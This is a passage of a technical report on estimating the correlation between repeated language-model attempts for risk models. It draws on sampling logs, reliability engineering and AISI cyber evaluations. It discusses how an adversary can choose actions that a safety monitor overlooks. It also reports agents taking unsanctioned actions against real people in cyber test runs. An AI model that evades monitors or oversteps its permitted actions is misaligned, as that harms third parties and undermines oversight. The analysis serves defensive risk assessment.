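where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The individual parts cancel out as the panel grows, but the shared part remains. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the error falls from 20% for one judge to about 14% for an unlimited panel. Models from different families had an average r of about 0.6 in the data. (Correlations between hidden scores aren't directly comparable with correlations between recorded errors, such as ρ.)

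A panel can also improve by changing how many approvals it requires. If approving a bad program does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more than a bare majority. Choosing the threshold based on these harms reduced the average loss by 13%, even when the calculation assumed that the judges were independent. Allowing for correlation reduced it by a further 3%.

### When a mixture beats its best member

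Suppose three models answer yes/no questions and A is the most accurate. The vote differs from A's answer only when B and C both disagree with A, so

vote accuracy − A's accuracy = P(A wrong, B and C right) − P(A right, B and C wrong).

If A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among the three is right 92.8% of the time. With B and C at 70%, the vote falls to 86.8%, which is worse than A alone, and the break-even point is 75%. If B and C are right 80% of the time but always give the same answer, their answer always wins, so the vote is right only 80% of the time. To improve on the best member, the weaker members therefore need to be nearly as accurate as it is and to be right on some of the questions it gets wrong.

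Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that a vote among 15 models lost to the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models missed one of the 305 multiple-choice questions, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In a test of 17 models that answer questions about images, Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, gave more accurate models more weight and had mixed results. The table compares these votes with Kohli's:

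| Voters | Test | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Nine judges | SNLI (sentence pairs) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Nine judges | AlphaNLI (explanations) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| 15 models | Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| 17 models, weighted vote | VQAv2 (images) | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 17 models, weighted vote | GQA (images) | 64.3% | 64.0% |

The Colombian vote was still about ten points better than the average of its members, whose scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Voting can therefore make sense for someone who doesn't know which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options, 15 random guessers would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore not evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answers.

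Accuracy mattered more than diversity in the Fermi experiments too. Fortuna and Bertalanič evaluated 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made from each model alone, but the mixture was not reliably better than a team made only from its best member. No mixture significantly beat a team made only from the most accurate model overall. Across five-model mixtures, team error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were (correlation 0.98) and hardly at all on how similar their errors were (−0.10).

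Mixtures can do better when labelled examples are used to learn which combinations of votes to trust. Bugaud trained a small classifier to rank candidate answers by features such as how many model families supported each one and how accurate those models were. The classifier scored 66.5% on GQA, 2.2 points above the best single model. Family membership is useful because errors correlated more strongly within families (0.67) than between them (0.53), so five votes from one family deserve less weight than five from different families.

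### Independently written software

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and returns the majority output. The method assumes that the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar data warranted launching an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. On a million further tests, six programs never failed and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed together much more often than independence would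 predict, with as many as eight failing on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can produce such results. Let d(x) be the share of all programs that programmers might write that would fail on input x, and let p be its average over inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail with probability

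E[d(x)²] = p² + Var(d).

This is the same calculation as for repeated attempts, with inputs in place of tasks. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose a program fails on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, a majority vote of three programs fails on only 0.03% of them. If instead half of all programs fail on each of a particular 2% of inputs, and none fail on the rest, the vote fails on 1%, the same as a single program.

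Using different development methods can reduce joint failures if different inputs are hard for each method. For methods A and B, the probability that both programs fail is E[d_A(x)d_B(x)], which equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of d_A and d_B. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than independence would predict. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way and shows that different methods reduce joint failures. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would have little effect. The weak effect of rewording prompts fits that conclusion.

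### Programs written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

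Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

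Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful. Their counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. This is true of 31.3% of groups, which accounts for the 131 failures that remained (31.3% of 419). Before voting, the same inputs caused an average of 157 failures per program across all 48 programs (18 × 419/48), so voting removed only about a sixth of these failures. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that had failed on 10,469 inputs.

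More diverse programs didn't beat the best model in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment. Votes from the best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, passed every test 97% of the time, compared with 98% for a single GPT-OSS program.

### New information

The 200 random tests missed the geometry mistake because inputs that reveal it are rare. For a program with only this mistake, the tests had about an 8% chance of including one. A test with three points nearly in a line, and a circle just large enough to contain them, would expose it. Seeing that test fail would give an agent a reason to change its method, which it would not get from sampling the original prompt again.

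New information can help as much as many retries. If θ is 0.05, thirty independent attempts have a 79% chance of at least one success. If a document raises θ to 0.8, a single attempt does slightly better. New information can also make voting work by making the right answer the most common one. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, the source's definitions corrected most of the model's errors, although many had recurred in every sample.

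Some questions can't be answered reliably without more information. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Manrique and colleagues tested the models without internet access or tools, and suggest grounding answers in legal sources. But they also cite earlier tests in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

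Tools help only if they address the cause of the mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models to list the factors in a Fermi estimate and had software multiply them. This increased the model team's error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. The models were choosing bad factors, so correct arithmetic didn't help. Supplying a fixed list of reference values made the results even worse. The researchers did not test retrieval of facts specific to each question.

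A retry with added information may also succeed by luck. In the OpenHands log, 16% of plain retries succeeded after a first failure. To measure how much a document, tool or test result helps, a developer can randomly split the failed tasks into two groups, retry one group with the new information and the other without it, and compare the success rates.

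## What dependence should a risk model assume for retries by one model?

A risk model should use the dependence measured on similar tasks. Without measurements, the cautious assumption depends on whether harm requires every attempt to fail or just one to succeed. If every attempt must fail, as when a model checks the same file four times for malicious code, assuming independence greatly understates the risk, and a ρ of about 0.75 fits most recent logs much better. If a single success is enough to do harm, as in a cyberattack, a high ρ makes the risk look smaller, so an analyst needs evidence before assuming one.

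### The five dependence levels

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with human operators, who are often more likely than usual to make an error just after making another. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is a widely used method for estimating such risks. Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278, 1983) gives THERP five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that a second action fails if the first has failed. In the table, q is the second action's probability of failure when the outcome of the first is unknown.

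| Level | Second fails, given that the first failed | Equivalent ρ | If q = 5% | If q = 40.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 0 | 5% | 40% |
| Low | (1+19q)/20 | 0.05 | 10% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1+6q)/7 | 1/7, or about 0.14 | 19% | 49% |
| High | (1+q)/2 | 0.5 | 53% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five formulas as a weighted average of q and 1:

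P(second fails | first failed) = (1−a)q + a = q + a(1−q),

where a is the degree of dependence. This is the formula for a single retry, with a in place of ρ. An analyst can therefore read a measured ρ as a position on the THERP scale. The two Llama-3 models on mathematics, with values from 0.41 to 0.61, are close to high dependence. Most of the measured agents lie between high and complete, while the 0.21 fitted to GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench is nearer to moderate.

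The levels themselves have little authority. Yang and Park note that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values 5%, 14.3% and 50% and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. To estimate a from data, count the w trials in which the first action failed and the m trials in which both failed. Then

a = (m − wq) / [w(1−q)].

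Yang and Park applied this to students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, a ranged from 20% to 100%. The individual figures are very rough because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with at most two joint failures, and they took q from another handbook. They conclude that no single level can represent the dependence between operators' actions.

The same formula can be applied to sampling logs. The OpenHands coding agent with GPT-5 failed 40.3% of its tasks on the first attempt and 33.9% on both of the first two attempts, so a = (0.339 − 0.403²)/(0.403 × 0.597) = 0.73.

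The arithmetic is the same for retries as in THERP, but the cause of the dependence differs. In THERP, one failure makes the next more likely, and analysts choose a level of dependence by asking how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. In a newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts ask how the first failure changes the context of the second action. With fresh retries, the dependence comes from the task, not from a changed context, so waiting an hour or moving to another server probably would not lower ρ. The NRC's question does apply to an agent that continues from its own failed work.

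### Four failures in a row

A level with the right ρ gives the exact answer for one retry but falls short over several. The table shows the probability that all four OpenHands attempts fail when each THERP level is applied again after every failure.

| Assumption | All four attempts fail |
|---|---|
| Zero dependence | 2.6% |
| Low dependence | 3.3% |
| Moderate dependence | 4.7% |
| High dependence | 13.9% |
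| Measured ρ of 0.73 at every step | 24.0% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.73 | 28.8% |
| Observed | 30.0% |
| Complete dependence | 40.3% |

Assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of eleven, and assuming high dependence understates it by a factor of two. Even using the measured ρ gives a risk of only 24%, because a fixed level of dependence doesn't account for the remaining tasks being harder after each failed attempt. The degree of dependence calculated from the log is 0.73 for the second attempt, 0.88 for the third and 0.92 for the fourth.

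A beta-binomial model reproduces most of this rise. After r failures its degree of dependence is

a_r = rρ / [1 + (r−1)ρ],

which here gives 0.73, 0.85 and 0.89. The formula also shows what high dependence would mean if 0.5 described the set of tasks instead of every step: the degree would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 and 0.75, and the chance of four failures would be 19% instead of 14%.

A fixed level is the most optimistic assumption consistent with the first two attempts. When attempts are independent given the task, each later retry is at least as likely to fail as the second attempt was, so using 84% for every retry gives the lowest possible chance of four failures.

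### The beta factor

Engineers who assess redundant hardware use another model, for common-cause failures. Two backup pumps may break down separately, or one flood may disable both. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes which disable every copy at once. When failures are rare, the probability that all n copies fail is approximately

βq + [(1−β)q]ⁿ.

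The second term soon becomes negligible, so adding pumps cannot bring the risk below βq. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) covers common-cause failure and human reliability in separate chapters, but retries by a language model resemble both. They are repeated actions by one agent, as in THERP, and they share a cause of failure, as two pumps in one room do.

The shared cause for a language model would be a task that it cannot solve at all. Suppose a share c of tasks is impossible and each attempt at any other task fails independently with the same probability. This exact version of the model also works when failures are common. With c = 33.1% and a failure probability of 10.7% on the remaining tasks, it matches the first two OpenHands attempts. The beta factor is then 0.331/0.403, or 0.82. In general,

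β = ρ / [1 − q(1−ρ)],

so β and ρ are nearly equal when q is small.

The beta factor model puts the chance of four failures at 33.1%, the highest value consistent with the first two attempts. The fixed level gives the lowest, 24.0%, and the observed rate, 30.0%, lies between them. For ten failures in a row, the fixed level gives 8.5%, the beta-binomial about 23%, and the beta factor still 33.1%. Two attempts per task are therefore enough to estimate the risk with one retry, but they leave a wide range of estimates for ten retries.

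### A task with its own record

If testers have already run the model many times on the same task, they can estimate θ directly and treat further attempts as independent, though they still have to allow for uncertainty about θ. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in three attempts.

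After three successes in ten attempts, taking θ to be exactly 0.3 gives a 2.8% chance that ten more attempts would all fail. But ten attempts leave a wide range of plausible values for θ. If every value was equally plausible beforehand, the results give θ a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8, and the chance of ten more failures is 5.5%. For twenty more failures, the chances are 0.08% and 1.0% respectively.

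Uncertainty about θ thus has the same effect as differences between tasks. The beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8 has a ρ of 1/13, or about 0.08, slightly above low dependence. With the same starting assumption, ρ is 1/(N+3) after N attempts, so it shrinks as testers run the task more times.

Starting assumptions about θ matter most when a model has never succeeded at a task. Suppose it has failed 12 times. If all values of θ were equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 88%. If the task instead came from a set like the OpenHands tasks, where many are nearly impossible, the chance is 39%, and 12 failures are not enough to tell which estimate is right.

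*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem by using a set of starting distributions and reporting the range of results. In this example, an analyst would report 39% to 88%, or a wider range if other starting distributions were also reasonable. This is more honest than reporting a single figure from one distribution.

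### A task from a tested class

More often, the analyst knows how the model does on similar tasks but has no record for this one. The analyst can then estimate both s and ρ from the similar tasks and use a beta-binomial with those values to calculate the chance that several attempts all fail. If the log already has as many attempts per task as the risk model needs, the analyst can skip the fit and use the observed rate at which that many attempts all fail.

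The class of tasks has to be a close match. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks. On tasks that would take a person over half an hour, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded in 91% of attempts at document processing but only 50% at web research. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of attempts at web research but only 12% at software engineering.

Mixing such classes distorts ρ as well as s. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 12% of its attempts in software engineering and in 68% and 54% in the other two domains. Pooling the three domains would give a ρ of 0.23 even if every task within a domain were equally hard. An analyst who knows that a task is in software engineering should use the 12% and the ρ measured within that domain.

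The class should also specify the model version and the computing budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. Chance could explain that difference, but the later version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had not solved. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. An estimate based on attempts made under the limit would overstate the chance that an attacker with a larger budget fails.

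### No record at all

Four sets of results from the discussion of coverage allow a test of whether high dependence is a defensible default when nobody has data. In each, testers recorded how often one attempt failed and how often all four attempts failed. The table compares the observed rate of four failures with the rate an analyst would have predicted from the single-attempt rate alone.

| Model and tasks | One attempt fails | Independent | High dependence at each step | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.75 | Observed |
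|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, software issues | 40% | 2.6% | 14% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | 71% | 25% | 44% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 44% | 3.8% | 16% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 12% | 0.02% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

Assuming high dependence gives a much closer estimate of joint failure than assuming independence in all four rows, but it still understates joint failure in three of them. A beta-binomial with ρ = 0.75 is close in those three but overstates the risk for GPT-6 Astra about ninefold. For that model, assuming independence is a much larger and more dangerous error because it understates the risk by a factor of about 40.

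These results support a default ρ of 0.75 when the danger is that every attempt fails. A cautious analyst wants a value that most models stay below, and few published values exceed 0.75. Mustahsan and colleagues also tested o4-mini deep research, an OpenAI agent, with eight attempts per question. Their figures, corrected for the small number of attempts, imply a ρ of about 0.65 on FRAMES and 0.60 on GAIA.

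The evidence for this default is weak. All four rows come from OpenAI models, faulty problems inflated the FrontierMath failures, and choosing 0.75 after seeing the results makes it appear to fit better than a forecast would have. The GPT-6 Astra results also suggest that newer models may have fewer impossible tasks, which would make the default too pessimistic. The default is a placeholder until someone runs the model on suitable tasks.

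### When every attempt must fail

Assuming a high ρ is cautious if harm occurs only when every attempt fails, but not if a single success is enough to cause harm. Dependence makes it more likely that all attempts have the same outcome, which raises the probability that every attempt fails and lowers the probability that at least one succeeds.

Suppose a company runs the same monitoring model three times on each action by an AI agent and blocks the action if any run raises an alarm. Each run misses 5% of harmful actions. If the runs were independent, all three would miss 0.0125% of harmful actions, or one in 8,000. If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.75, the beta-binomial distribution gives 3.3%, or one in 30, because the other two runs both miss most of the harmful actions that the first run misses.

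Complete dependence gives 5% here, which is the upper bound for harmful actions that resemble the test set. This bound doesn't hold against an adversary who searches for actions that the monitor overlooks rather than drawing from the test set at random. The monitor may fail nearly every time on the action such an adversary chooses. The risk model then needs a failure rate measured on deliberately chosen attacks, because adjusting ρ can't account for them.

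For a service that has to work every time, independence is instead the pessimistic assumption. Khanal and colleagues cite results for GPT-4o on a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, where it succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If the attempts were independent, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.9% of tasks. The 61% and 25% figures fit a beta-binomial with a ρ of about 0.42, a little below high dependence.

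### When one success is enough

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a randomly chosen system on one attempt, and ρ is 0.5. The table gives the chance of at least one success against a single target.

| Attempts on one target | 1 | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 23% | 39% |
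| Possible range with ρ = 0.5 | 5% | 9.5–41% | 9.5–92% | 9.5–100% |
| Complete dependence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A risk model that assumes independent retries greatly overstates the attacker's chances in the first 20 attempts. If retries were completely dependent, every attempt after the first would be useless, which is inconsistent with the 10,000-attempt Llama-3 logs.

The third row shows that s and ρ do little to determine the outcome of a long campaign. Its low and high ends come from two mixtures with the same s and ρ. At the low end, each attempt succeeds about half the time on 9.5% of targets and never on the rest. At the high end, 2.6% of targets always fall and each of the others has a 2.5% chance of falling on every attempt. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that, as attempts increase, the chance of success can approach any value from s/[s + ρ(1−s)] to 1. An analyst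 worried about a persistent attacker should therefore not rely on the beta-binomial's 39%.

More testing narrows this range slowly. Suppose a model seems unable to breach 30% of targets, but each attempt on them actually has a one in a thousand chance of success. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* bounds how much test results can differ between this case and one where the model can never breach those targets. With 12 attempts per target, the results would differ on fewer than one target in 250. With 10,000 attempts per target, the model would breach nearly all of that 30%. Ruling out a slow attack takes either thousands of attempts or an argument for why the target cannot be breached, such as a formal proof.

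The risk also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. In the beta-binomial example, 20 attempts on one system produce at least one success 17% of the time. One attempt on each of 20 systems does so 64% of the time, because each system is a new draw and the attempts are therefore independent. If the 20 systems run the same vulnerable software, they are more like a single target, and the probability is below 64%.

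If any single attempt can cause an accident, the probability of at least one accident in n attempts is at most n times the probability of an accident in one attempt. This bound holds however the attempts depend on each other, so it doesn't require ρ. The expected number of accidents is exactly the same product. When n is large, the product may exceed 1, and it is then useful only as an expected count.

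### Repeated attempts in current risk work

Published work treats repeated attempts in several ways, few of which can be applied directly to retries. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of no failures over a given number of future tasks. They assume that tasks are independent draws from the mix users bring, each in a fresh session, and they exclude long agent workflows, where one outcome affects the next through memory or tools. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a stream of different tasks but would be wrong for repeated attempts at one difficult task, so anyone borrowing the method has to check which situation applies.

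Work on rare harmful outputs starts from the probability of harm on each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that models generally considered safe give harmful answers to many queries if sampled often enough, even without jailbreak attempts. Because ordinary sampling would need far too many runs to measure the rarest cases, the method samples from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights the results to estimate the original model's probability of harm.

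*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how OpenAI estimates the frequency of a behaviour by simulating deployment, a method that becomes imprecise as the behaviour gets rarer. It also describes a forecast by Anthropic researchers that behaviours too rare to stand out in testing may matter at the scale of deployment. In the paper's own experiments on 12 models, the estimated probability of an extreme response varied a great deal with the model and the mix of prompts. This is the same problem as differences in θ. Harm on one query in ten million could come from a few prompts that nearly always cause it, or from a tiny risk on every prompt. The expected number of incidents is the same either way, but filtering prompts would help greatly in the first case and little in the second.

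AISI routinely uses repeated runs when it tests models for dangerous capabilities. On its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, AISI averages five or ten runs per model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. Given that average, the share of challenges it would solve within three attempts could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Counts of successes on each challenge would narrow the range.

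AISI estimates how long a task models can complete and calculates the uncertainty by resampling tasks and runs in a hierarchy. It warns that its longest estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, a shortage that more runs of the same six would not fix.

Repeated runs on one large test range still cover only a single task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

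Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that θ on this range is at least 78%. This is strong evidence about Zero Energy, but it doesn't let us estimate ρ, which requires several networks. A second company's network could have a θ near 1 or near 0.

Pooling runs from different models causes a similar problem. In one cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. If it accounted for 30 of the runs and nine of the 10 with unsanctioned actions, its own rate would be 30% and the rate for the others about 1%. A company planning to deploy one of these models needs that model's rate rather than the pooled 8%.

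### From sampling logs to a risk estimate

The following steps give a risk model what it needs, and most of them use runs that developers already make.

1. **Define the event.** Write down whether harm requires every attempt to fail or only one to succeed, how many attempts the risk model allows, and whether they share a target. Fix the model version, prompt, tools and computing budget. Restart each attempt without information from earlier ones, or treat it as a different process and test it separately.

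2. **Sample many tasks.** Draw them from the class to which the risk estimate will apply, and make at least four attempts at each. Two attempts give s and ρ, and the other two test whether the fitted curve holds. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest aiming for a standard error of 0.03 on ρ. By the usual approximation, a ρ of 0.7 would need about 160 tasks with four attempts each. The approximation assumes continuous scores, so for pass/fail results it is only a planning figure.

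3. **Keep every run.** Count a timeout as a failure if a real user would experience it as one. Dropping a run because of an unrelated server fault does no harm, but dropping runs that ended early because the task was hard makes the model look better than it is. Huang also warns that replaying recorded runs predicts fresh retries only if the provider has not changed the service and nobody has selected runs by their outcome.

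4. **Estimate the quantities that the event needs.** For a single retry, that is the share of first failures followed by a second failure. For several, fit a beta-binomial to the early attempts and compare it with the later ones. Use the fixed level and the beta factor as lower and upper limits on the chance that every attempt fails. Resample whole tasks to obtain an interval.

5. **Spend extra runs where they matter.** If the risk concerns one particular target, run the model on that target and carry the uncertainty about θ through the calculation. If it concerns thousands of attempts, choose some unsolved tasks at random and sample them much longer. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A rule that stops at the first success would inflate the success rate, so analysts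 should avoid it when estimating θ.

6. **Check the checker.** Review a sample of accepted answers for false passes, and check the answer keys of tasks that the model always fails.

7. **Report the counts.** Publish the number of tasks with no successes, one success and so on, together with s, ρ and their intervals. Give the final risk under independence and complete dependence next to the best estimate. A reader with a different number of attempts in mind, or a different harm, can then redo the calculation from the counts.
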